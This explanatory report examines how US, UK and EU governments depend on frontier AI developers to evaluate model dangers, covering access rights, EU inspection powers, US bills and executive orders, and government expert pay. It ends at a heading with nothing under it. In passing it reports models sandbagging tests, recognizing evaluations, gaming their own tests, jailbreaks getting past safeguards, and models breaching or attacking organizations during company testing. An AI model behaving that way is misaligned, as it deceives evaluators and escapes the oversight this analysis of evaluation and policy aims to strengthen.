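# Proposals to reduce government dependence on AI industry expertise

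## What governments depend on AI companies for

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union rely heavily on AI companies to find out whether those companies' own products are dangerous, for example whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A frontier developer knows how it built its model, employs many of the people able to test it and controls the machines it runs on. Proposals to reduce this dependence address different parts of the problem. They include legal rights to inspect models, higher pay for government experts, limits on staff moving between companies and government, independent testers, publicly owned computing power, and models that governments train themselves.

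### Four shortages

A developer might announce that its new model cannot give an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. An official who doubts this needs an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To run one and trust the result, a government needs all four of the following: access to the model and information about it, people who can interpret the findings, enough compute (the computing power used to train, run or test models), and freedom from the developer's influence.

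Without access from the company, even an independent laboratory with good biologists and its own chips may have only the public version of the model, which refuses to discuss the pathogen. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and a safeguard may be blocking it, which a determined user could get round. Testers with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, may never learn which is true. White-box access also opens the model's internal workings and its weights, the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes work in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A record of what the developer filtered would therefore also bear directly on its claim, but companies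 usually limit what they disclose about their data.

A government that had the weights, the records and the developer's own test results would still need experts to interpret them. If the results showed that the model answers nine in ten questions on a virology exam, somebody would have to judge whether the exam covers the steps at which amateurs fail, which may be steps at the laboratory bench, and whether the score reflects what the model can do. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure, according to the same survey, and in experiments models have underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Biologists and machine-learning engineers need to work together to make these judgements.

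A skilled government team with full access to a model but few chips might run each task only a few dozen times, and so miss successes that would appear only after thousands of attempts. It could not retrain the model to test how easily the safeguards can be removed. If it borrows the developer's servers, the developer controls the test conditions and may see the questions. Repeating the original training to check the developer's account of it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that this cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

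Finally, the government might have the model weights, biologists and chips it needs, and take accurate measurements, but still reach a bad conclusion. This could happen because the developer wrote the definition of "meaningful help", because the testers hope to work for the developer next year, or because the contract lets the developer end access if it dislikes the findings.

Developers themselves have had trouble determining whether their models have dangerous capabilities. In 2025, several announced either that new models had triggered early warnings in their tests or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. They added safeguards as a precaution, but they could not settle the question even with their own models, staff and chips. Nobody knows some of what governments do not know, so giving governments everything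 in a developer's files would not fill that gap.

### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

Governments also depend on AI companies for information about their models. A developer knows far more than the government does about what data went into training, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and the developer decides how much to share. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

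Regulatory capture occurs when policy or oversight comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. An information asymmetry between regulators and firms makes capture easier but is not itself capture. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulators of complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do. This deference can develop through ordinary working contact, without corruption.

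Scholars define capture differently. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would cover much of normal politics. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count only cases where industry influence leads to an outcome that goes against the public interest. By their definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. The drawback of the narrower definition is that people must agree on what the public interest is before they can diagnose capture, and the experts the team interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

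The most direct evidence on how AI companies influence American policy comes from 17 interviews that a research team held in January and February 2024. The team spoke for 40 to 60 minutes each with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The study's lead author showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

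| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and which solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly, in meetings, at events and over dinner | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research, or promote researchers, who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
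| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Some of the answers show how the shortages worsen one another. University researchers who lack large computers collaborate with the companies that own them, and one interviewee thought this tilted research towards what those companies find useful. A government that turns to academics for independent advice may therefore still depend indirectly on industry. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military, which knows them better and can always produce more.

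Interviews can reveal private dinners and slow replies to official questions, which leave little public record, but they cannot measure how much any of this changes policy. Fifteen experts picked agenda-setting and nine picked information management, but this does not show that agenda-setting has more effect, and the prepared table may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and the team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules on such models. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

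*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. This is some evidence that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical material, and it fits the interviews, since information overload came up in only one of the 17. Citation counts are a crude measure of influence and don't cover what companies tell officials in private. Still, both studies suggest that developers' advantage lies less in how much they submit than in what they withhold and which questions they get officials to ask.

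### Secrecy or lack of skill

People who agree that governments depend too much on AI developers disagree about why. Some emphasize secrecy. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies decide whether to give testers access, and grant it under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so both know the arrangement from the government's side. They argue that without guaranteed access, even a fully independent overseer can evaluate only what the company lets it see.

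The problem is worse for models that a company uses internally and has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with laws, which typically apply to models above some level of computing power or capability. A regulator needs to know a model's computing power or capability to show that the law covers it, but has no authority to demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. On this view, more experts would help little, because they may not know the model exists.

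The other group thinks the state could not make good use of what it was given. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) cites a US order in June 2026 that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models entirely. Unnamed officials and others suggested that the order was a response to a method of getting past Fable's safeguards, but Bailey writes that less capable models, public since October 2025, had the same weakness. He concludes that the government may lack the in-house capacity to tell a new danger from an old one. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the government published no reasons for the order and may have had other information. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, acknowledges that the American and British AI safety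 institutes had by most accounts hired able people.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a more radical version of this argument. It argues that disclosure can remedy secrecy but not a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can understand, especially once a system can game its own tests. That may well be right, but it also applies to the developers' own safety teams, so it is a reason to doubt everyone's evaluations and only partly a reason to move them from companies to the state.

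If governments depend on AI companies because the companies keep information secret, the remedy is a law that compels access, which may cost little. But if the problem is a lack of technical skill, governments will need to hire and train people before they can make use of the documents they obtain. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) a small, excellent team with "neither the funding nor the access" to work alongside the developers, which suggests that the United States had both problems. Each problem makes the other harder to fix, because officials without technical knowledge do not know what to ask for, and experts with nothing to examine have little reason to stay. Borrowing experts from industry fills the gap quickly, but von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that it can deepen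 the dependence over time if the agency does not build up its own knowledge.

### The case for relying on industry

Some writers do not see this dependence as a problem. Governments rely on private expertise in many fields, and some older regulatory theory recommends it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes management-based regulation, in which a firm must assess the risks of its own business and write a plan to control them. Elected governments choose the goals, and industry works out how to reach them at the lowest cost.

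The best argument for this arrangement compares it with governments as they are. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's point that it is a fallacy to reject an institution for falling short of an unattainable ideal. Real AI regulators must trade off expertise, speed and democratic accountability, and rules detailed enough to be useful soon go out of date. The people closest to the technology notice this first, so standards that industry and other groups write together can change faster than legislation. They also cross borders more easily, as standards for the internet and mobile phones have done. Ball adds that only the developer can take primary responsibility for some safety work, such as securing training data or monitoring how customers use a model. He also thinks that legislatures tend to underfund technical agencies, and that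 a central regulator independent of AI companies would still attract pressure from lawyers, doctors, media firms and others whose income AI threatens.

Mueller and Yoo concede that those with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. How much this matters depends on whether the government can check the work it leaves to others. Checking is easy in a case Taylor describes, where an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied machine-checkable proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes. A state could safely leave writing such proofs to industry. The claim about the biological weapon comes with no such proof, and checking it takes much the same access, skill and compute as making it did. Internet standards also differ from safety tests in who is harmed by a mistake. A company whose equipment cannot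 connect to anyone else's loses customers, while the harm from a misused model falls mostly on strangers. Von Knebel writes that Boeing lobbied successfully for the power to certify its own work, and that critical faults in the 737 MAX went undetected.

The argument for a division of labour is therefore strongest for writing technical specifications and building test equipment, and weakest for deciding whether a model has passed. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar division, in which industry could pay for shared testing tools but not for the process that defines "safe", and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

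### Three questions for each remedy

A remedy can reduce one shortage and leave the government just as dependent on AI companies for the others, or dependent on somebody new. Assessing a remedy therefore means asking which of the four shortages it reduces, who supplies what is still missing, and whether that supplier can refuse or set terms.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and which oversees them under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, which would reduce the shortage of access, at least for models nearing release. Private companies would supply most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent, the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported, so the body would largely borrow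 its machines and experts from the industry it was testing. A board of independent technical experts and open-source representatives would lead the work, which offers some protection, though Taylor objects that the plan still puts the measuring inside the institutions being measured. Developers could at first decline to take part. They would lose that choice only if the process proved effective and testing became a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

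## Legal rights to test and inspect models

A legal right of access requires a developer to let officials, or experts acting for them, examine a model. The European Union has had such a right since August 2026. The United States relies on a voluntary arrangement, although senators have proposed making access compulsory. These measures differ in how much of a model officials can inspect, when they can inspect it, and what happens to a company that refuses.

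### Levels of access

A tester with black-box access can often prove that a model is dangerous but can rarely prove that it is safe. If a model explains a difficult step in making a pathogen, the tester has found a dangerous capability, but a refusal may only mean that a safeguard is blocking the answer. A developer can remove part of this doubt by offering a version with the safeguards switched off, though the tester still has to trust that the model being tested is the one the public will get. A cap on the number of questions may also cause the tester to miss rare failures.

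Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text sometimes reveals that a model recognized a test, or that it worked out an answer and then left it out of its response. But models can also reach an answer without writing down the steps. Testers with access to a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a question, can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize the pattern that accompanies a piece of knowledge. They can then check whether that pattern appears when the model denies having the knowledge. They can also alter the numbers while the model runs, for instance to suppress a pattern linked to being tested, and see whether its answers change. Probes make mistakes, so their results are evidence rather than proof. Testers with this level of access still cannot retrain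 the model.

With access to the weights, a tester can train away a model's refusals using a modest set of examples and measure what the model can do without them. A thief could do the same, as could anyone who downloaded an open-weight model. Retraining is also a useful check on sandbagging, because a model that has been hiding an ability will often show it after a little training on correct answers. If the government runs the tests on its own machines, the developer never has to see the questions. But the weights reveal little about how the company made the model or how it uses it. They contain no list of training documents or record of past accidents, and they can't show whether the staff who monitor customers respond to alarms.

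A tester with the same access as an employee may be able to read training records, internal test results and incident logs, try unreleased models, and ask the engineers what went wrong. Such a tester could discover, for example, that a company ran a test five times and reported the best result. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model attacked three organizations. Both incidents happened during the companies' own tests, so officials who examined only the public products could not have found them.

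An auditor who reads a developer's logs without running the model may learn more about the developer's conduct than a laboratory that holds the model's weights. But the auditor may learn much less about the model's virology capabilities.

### The European Union's power to inspect

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose AI models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It would normally begin by using Article 91 to demand documents and written answers from a company by a deadline. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

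The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out when the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The Office may do so if the company's written answers are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must consult a board of member state representatives but does not need the board's consent. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

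Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which let software send questions to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out this access in more detail. Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the company's own employees can reach.

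Article 2 also addresses ways a company could formally comply but still obstruct a test. The Commission can set a minimum speed and volume of answers, so a developer cannot offer a connection too slow to use. It can also require the company to disable logging that would record the tests, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With those logs, a developer could read the questions, learn what officials suspect and prepare its next version for the same tests.

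The Commission may request only the access that suits the purpose of each evaluation. A company might object that a request for weights is disproportionate, or that the regulation goes further than the wording of Article 92 allows. A company that resists could be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with €20 billion in yearly sales, 3% would be €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

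The Commission has so far used these powers to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it was using Article 91 to question more than 30 providers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

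*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December a spokesperson could say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings might open in December or January.

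After four months, the law has given the Commission compulsory answers instead of voluntary ones. This is a gain, because a false or incomplete answer now carries a fine. But the answers are still the companies' own accounts, and the Commission has not announced an inspection of any model. Three European civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations. A right of access does not give the EU the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as how much compute they used and how their models scored, and the groups' open letter, which Uuk summarizes, also calls on the EU to build that capacity.

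### Voluntary access and compulsory bills in the United States

The American government has an executive order that invites developers to share their models. A Senate bill would compel them to.

| | AI Act, Article 92 | Executive Order 14409 | Senate bill S.5061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Not passed |
| Must developers give access? | Yes, on request | No | Yes |
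| When | By a deadline the Commission sets | Up to 30 days before release to selected partners | At least 21 days before release |
| What officials receive | Up to weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access | Unspecified | Weights, and the files and software needed to run the model |
| Risks in view | Breaches of the Act and systemic risks | Cyber capabilities | Serious risks to national security, economic security, or public health or safety |
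| Penalty for refusing | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None | At least $100,000 a day |
| Can officials stop a release? | Yes | No | No |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies use a classified set of tests for this decision. Developers may then give the government early access and help it choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model next. The order provides for at most 30 days of early access, and a company could offer only two. The order does not cover models that are good at biology but poor at hacking.

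The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes gaps that would open if large developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model were narrow, or the review were too short to find the risks. Outsiders have trouble judging whether any of these conditions holds. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

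In July US Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, proposed S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers would have to give their models' weights to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which would test the models and share guidance that developers could ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that a company could release its model before the tests were finished. The bill also has no process for resolving disagreements over the results. The government would therefore learn of a danger early, but the developer would decide what to do about it.

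A developer could also avoid the fine by complying late. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to notify the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, so a developer could release a model without telling the NSA, wait for the notice and comply within the week. This might be tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but withdrawing an open-weight model achieves much less because people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. The minimum fine is also small for a large company. At $100,000 a day, refusing to comply for a full year would cost $36.5 million, although a court could set a higher rate.

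Deciding which models the bill covers would bring back some of the dependence on industry that the bill aims to reduce. The bill covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to test for this. Its members would include officials, independent specialists and experts affiliated with AI developers. Members would have to disclose their interests and abstain from votes that would directly benefit their employers. But a general rule on how to measure hacking ability affects every developer, so it may be hard to say when an industry member should abstain. Until the tests exist, companies would largely judge for themselves whether the bill covers their models.

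The bill only partly addresses the shortage of compute. The NSA would have to make a test-bed available and draw on resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, so it is unclear how much of those resources the NSA could still use.

On 24 September Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced a more demanding bill. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. It sets a 45-day period, compared with 21 days in the earlier bill. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September.

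A third approach would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would do this and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests. King & Spalding's lawyers thought Warner's July proposals were unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which may give such proposals a better chance in 2027.

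### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Five Democratic senators describe the sequence of events in a letter that the Office of Senator Mark Warner published with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The Commerce Department's order of 12 June applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the company disabled both models within hours. The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days. The department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

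On 26 June OpenAI also limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, though no public order required it to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as confirmation that the supposedly voluntary programme was a system of compulsory approval. That is a reasonable reading, but the government never published its demands, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without pressure.

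These events show that a government can have great leverage over a developer without an access law. A company that has just lost its main product worldwide has strong reason to answer questions, demonstrate its safeguards or hand over a model for testing. Other companies that see this may offer access before the government asks. Executive Order 14409 may therefore give the government access to more models than its wording suggests.

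Officials with this kind of leverage still need a way to learn when to use it. In this case, they acted after the models were already on sale, because of a concern that the senators' letter calls "a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards). Officials who can shut down a model but cannot routinely examine it depend on others to warn them. They also have to bargain for information each time, and a company may disclose only enough to end that dispute. An access law would let them examine a model before anything had gone wrong, and they could find it safe.

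The senators also argued that when export controls are used this way, customers who cannot predict a shutdown will turn to Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after the order, but this is weak evidence of customers leaving, because share prices rise for many reasons. Their complaint about procedure is stronger. They asked the administration which legal powers it was relying on, which officials decide, how a company can present technical evidence and how it can appeal. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process that Congress would write into law.

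### Twelve testers and 21 days

People who think the government mainly lacks skill argue that access without staff would change little. Suppose an agency has 12 testers and receives a model's weights 21 calendar days before release, as S.5061 would require. If it divides the testers equally among four risk areas, such as biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of human control, each area gets three people for 15 working days, or 45 person-days.

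The three people testing each area have three weeks to get the model running, confirm that it performs as well on their machines as on the developer's, adapt their tests, run them, interpret the results and write a report. If setup takes a week, 30 person-days remain for each area. If a second developer submits a model in the same three weeks, each area of each model gets 22.5 person-days, including setup. Three people might repeat a set of standard tests in that time, but they would struggle to design new ones, and a company that knew the standard tests could prepare for them.

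A longer testing period would allow more work on each model. A period of 45 calendar days contains about 32 working days, which gives the same team 384 person-days, or 96 for each area. To do as much work in 21 days, the agency would need 13 or 14 more testers. But a longer deadline doesn't increase the team's capacity over the year. If each tester works 220 days, the team has 2,640 person-days a year, which is enough for 14 models at 180 person-days each but only six at 384. If lawmakers lengthened the testing period without paying for more testers, the agency would test fewer models in more depth.

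The calculation so far favours the sceptics, but better access can also save work. Suppose that testers with black-box access spend 20 of their 45 person-days trying to get round a model's safeguards, and that with the weights they could train the refusals away in five. Having the weights would save them 15 person-days, a third of their allotment, and could make them more confident in a negative result. Hiring more people to test the public version might never give them that confidence.

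Checking records takes even less labour. One competent official with a right to see incident logs could learn in an afternoon that a model had escaped from a test, while a team of 120 without that right might never find out, even with 1,800 person-days over the same three weeks. The sceptics' claim therefore holds better for measuring what a model can do than for finding out what a company has done.

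In the June dispute, by contrast, skill mattered more than access. Bailey objected that older, less capable models that were already public had the same weakness as Fable. Anyone with the jailbreak could have checked this in a few days by trying it on those models, so an access law would not have helped answer that question.

Some tests would not fit into the final 21 days, however many people the agency hired. For example, to find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers may need to recruit two groups, give one of them the model and watch both for weeks or months. The agency would have to start well before the 21 days began, probably with an earlier version of the model, and then check whether the result held for the finished one.

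### Objections and replies

Giving a government the weights creates another place where someone could steal them and then strip out the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warns that even the voluntary order may concentrate sensitive model details in federal systems and make them a target. S.5061 would go further and bring the weights of every covered model to one centre. The NSA has long experience of guarding secrets, yet in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of the agency's hacking tools.

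Officials can avoid holding a copy of the model by testing it on the developer's own machines, which the EU's rules allow, but they then depend on the company to run those machines honestly. Logging also involves a tradeoff between independence and security, because logs that would show the developer an official's questions might also reveal an intruder copying the weights. The regulation lets the Commission have logging disabled only as far as the evaluation requires, and the Commission could reduce the remaining risk by keeping its own record of each session. For most purposes, testing on the developer's premises seems better. The case for taking a copy is strongest when officials have reason to suspect that a company would interfere.

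Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets, since a competitor could save a lot of money by learning how a rival trained its model. The European Commission's regulation has detailed safeguards for these secrets. If the Commission accuses a company of breaking the law, the company may see the evidence, which could include a rival's documents, but only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted versions. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for the accused company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end. Outside experts who test models for the Commission must also keep what they see confidential.

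S.5061 would let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that make their software, use the NSA's test-bed to try models before release. This would help a power company, for example, find out whether a new model could break into its network. It would also make developers' secrets harder to keep, because many more people would have access to unreleased models, and some of them might work for competitors. To protect proprietary information, the bill would limit what researchers could publish, but this would make it harder for anyone outside the government to check the NSA's conclusions.

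A compulsory test also delays useful products, including models that defenders want for finding flaws in their own software. Under S.5061 the delay would be at least 21 days, but the company would know about it in advance and could use the time for its own final checks. The unplanned shutdown in June lasted 18 days for Fable's users and interrupted work they had already begun. A short, predictable wait before release may well be less disruptive than an occasional emergency afterwards, provided that the tests do prevent some emergencies. A drawback of the fixed limit is that if the NSA found something alarming on the twentieth day, it could only advise the company.

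The most serious objection is that access laws mostly apply too late. The duty in S.5061 would begin when a developer prepares to put a model on the market. Early access under the executive order comes shortly before the model goes to outside partners, although developers may ask for an assessment of a model still under development. A company could use a powerful model internally for months, to write software or to train its successor, without triggering either provision.

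The EU's AI Act has a similar problem because it exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can punish companies for incidents during internal tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it may have to settle how far its powers extend over companies' internal research.

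Some American groups want the law to cover internal use directly. In an open letter to senators on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations called for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. Developers could reasonably reply that they make many experimental versions and soon discard most of them. An agency with 12 testers could not examine them all. Lawmakers could address this by requiring examination only at a point that matters for safety, such as when a company lets a model work on the company's systems without a person approving each step.

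A duty to report would be a more modest first step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes several state laws and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have large developers report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports would be the companies' own accounts and would not let officials test the models. But officials would at least learn that a model exists, which they need to know before they can ask to see it.

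## Higher pay and faster hiring for government experts

An agency that gains access to models still needs people who can examine them. Governments recruit AI experts from the same small group as frontier developers, which pay much more. In the United States, federal law limits what most agencies can pay. Congress has made exceptions, but most cover few people, and agencies have left most positions under the largest one unfilled.

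### Pay limits in the United States

The US government pays most of its professional staff on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps each. In the 2026 pay tables from the White House (2025), the top grade pays from $126,384 to $164,301. Agencies add a percentage that depends on where the employee works (33.94% in Washington and 46.34% in San Francisco), but the total may not exceed $197,200. An expert in the top grade reaches this limit at the third step in San Francisco and at the sixth in Washington, and the remaining steps bring no further raise.

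Bonuses help only a little. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood explain in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that an agency can offer staff an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or up to 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. But total pay is capped at $253,100 in 2026, so someone with a salary of $197,200 can receive at most $55,900 in bonuses that year, or 28% of salary.

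CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was called CAISI until 2026. The centre offered a research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 in a December 2025 advertisement, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Salvador and his co-authors, who work at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Their figure comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, usually including company shares that may rise or fall in value. The figure is rough, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between pay at the centre and at AI companies.

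### Exceptions to the limits

The main exceptions differ in whether they raise pay, speed up hiring or let an agency borrow another organization's employee. The last column of the table compares each salary ceiling with a developer's $500,000 pay package.

| Route | Salary ceiling in 2026 | Other limits | Share of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | $253,100 with bonuses | 39% |
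| Direct hire | Same as the post's normal ceiling | Open to technical AI roles through 2028 | 39% |
| Energy Department scientific posts | $228,000 | 60 people | 46% |
| Critical position pay | $253,100, or more with OPM's approval | 800 posts across the government | 51% |
| Critical position pay for investment staff | $400,000 | 400 of the 800 posts | 80% |
| NIST critical technical experts | $292,300 | 15 people, until August 2027 | 58% |
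| Loan from a university or nonprofit | Depends on the lender | Excludes companies that seek a profit | Varies |

Direct hire lets an agency choose a suitable applicant without the usual scoring and ranking. NIST used it to advertise technical jobs at the centre evaluating American and foreign models. The appointments could run for up to four years without a new competition. They could also begin with a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. Such a trial is a considerable risk for someone with a secure job elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, reports that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year.

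NIST has the highest pay ceiling available for AI testers without special approval. The U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* section lets it pay scientists and engineers up to the Vice President's official salary, $292,300 in 2026. A freeze on the pay of senior political officials did not lower this ceiling because it did not change the Vice President's official rate, as OPM's *Updated Guidance Pay Freeze for Certain Senior Political Officials* explains. But the 15 positions must cover all of NIST, which also needs experts in other fields, such as quantum computing. The Energy Department, whose laboratories have extensive expertise in nuclear and biological weapons, has four times as many positions under the U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*, but with a lower salary ceiling.

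Critical position pay is open to any agency that needs an extremely high level of expertise for an important mission. The law allows 800 such posts at a time. According to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), 15 agencies had permission for a total of 65 posts in 2025 but used the higher pay for only 25 people. OPM attributes this low use to its own rules, which required "exceptional circumstances" for salaries near the top of the range and the President's approval for anything higher. It removed both requirements in August 2026, and its director can now approve salaries above $253,100.

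The new rule may not be enough. An agency must still show that it has struggled to recruit and that other incentives would fail, supply data on market pay, and find the money in its own budget. According to *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), the higher rate is also temporary. OPM reviews it each year, and the employee cannot appeal if the agency cuts it. Use of the authority should now rise quickly if agencies left the places empty mainly because of paperwork, but probably not if they lacked money.

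In May 2026 President Trump used existing law to approve salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 people who work on national security investments, such as deals to secure supplies of critical minerals. OPM expects this to cost $44 million to $59 million more a year than paying them $253,100 each. The group does not include AI testers, but the law would let OPM approve similar pay for them. If agencies filled all 400 investment posts and kept the 65 earlier ones, 335 places would remain for all other experts.

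### Pay and recruitment in Britain and the EU

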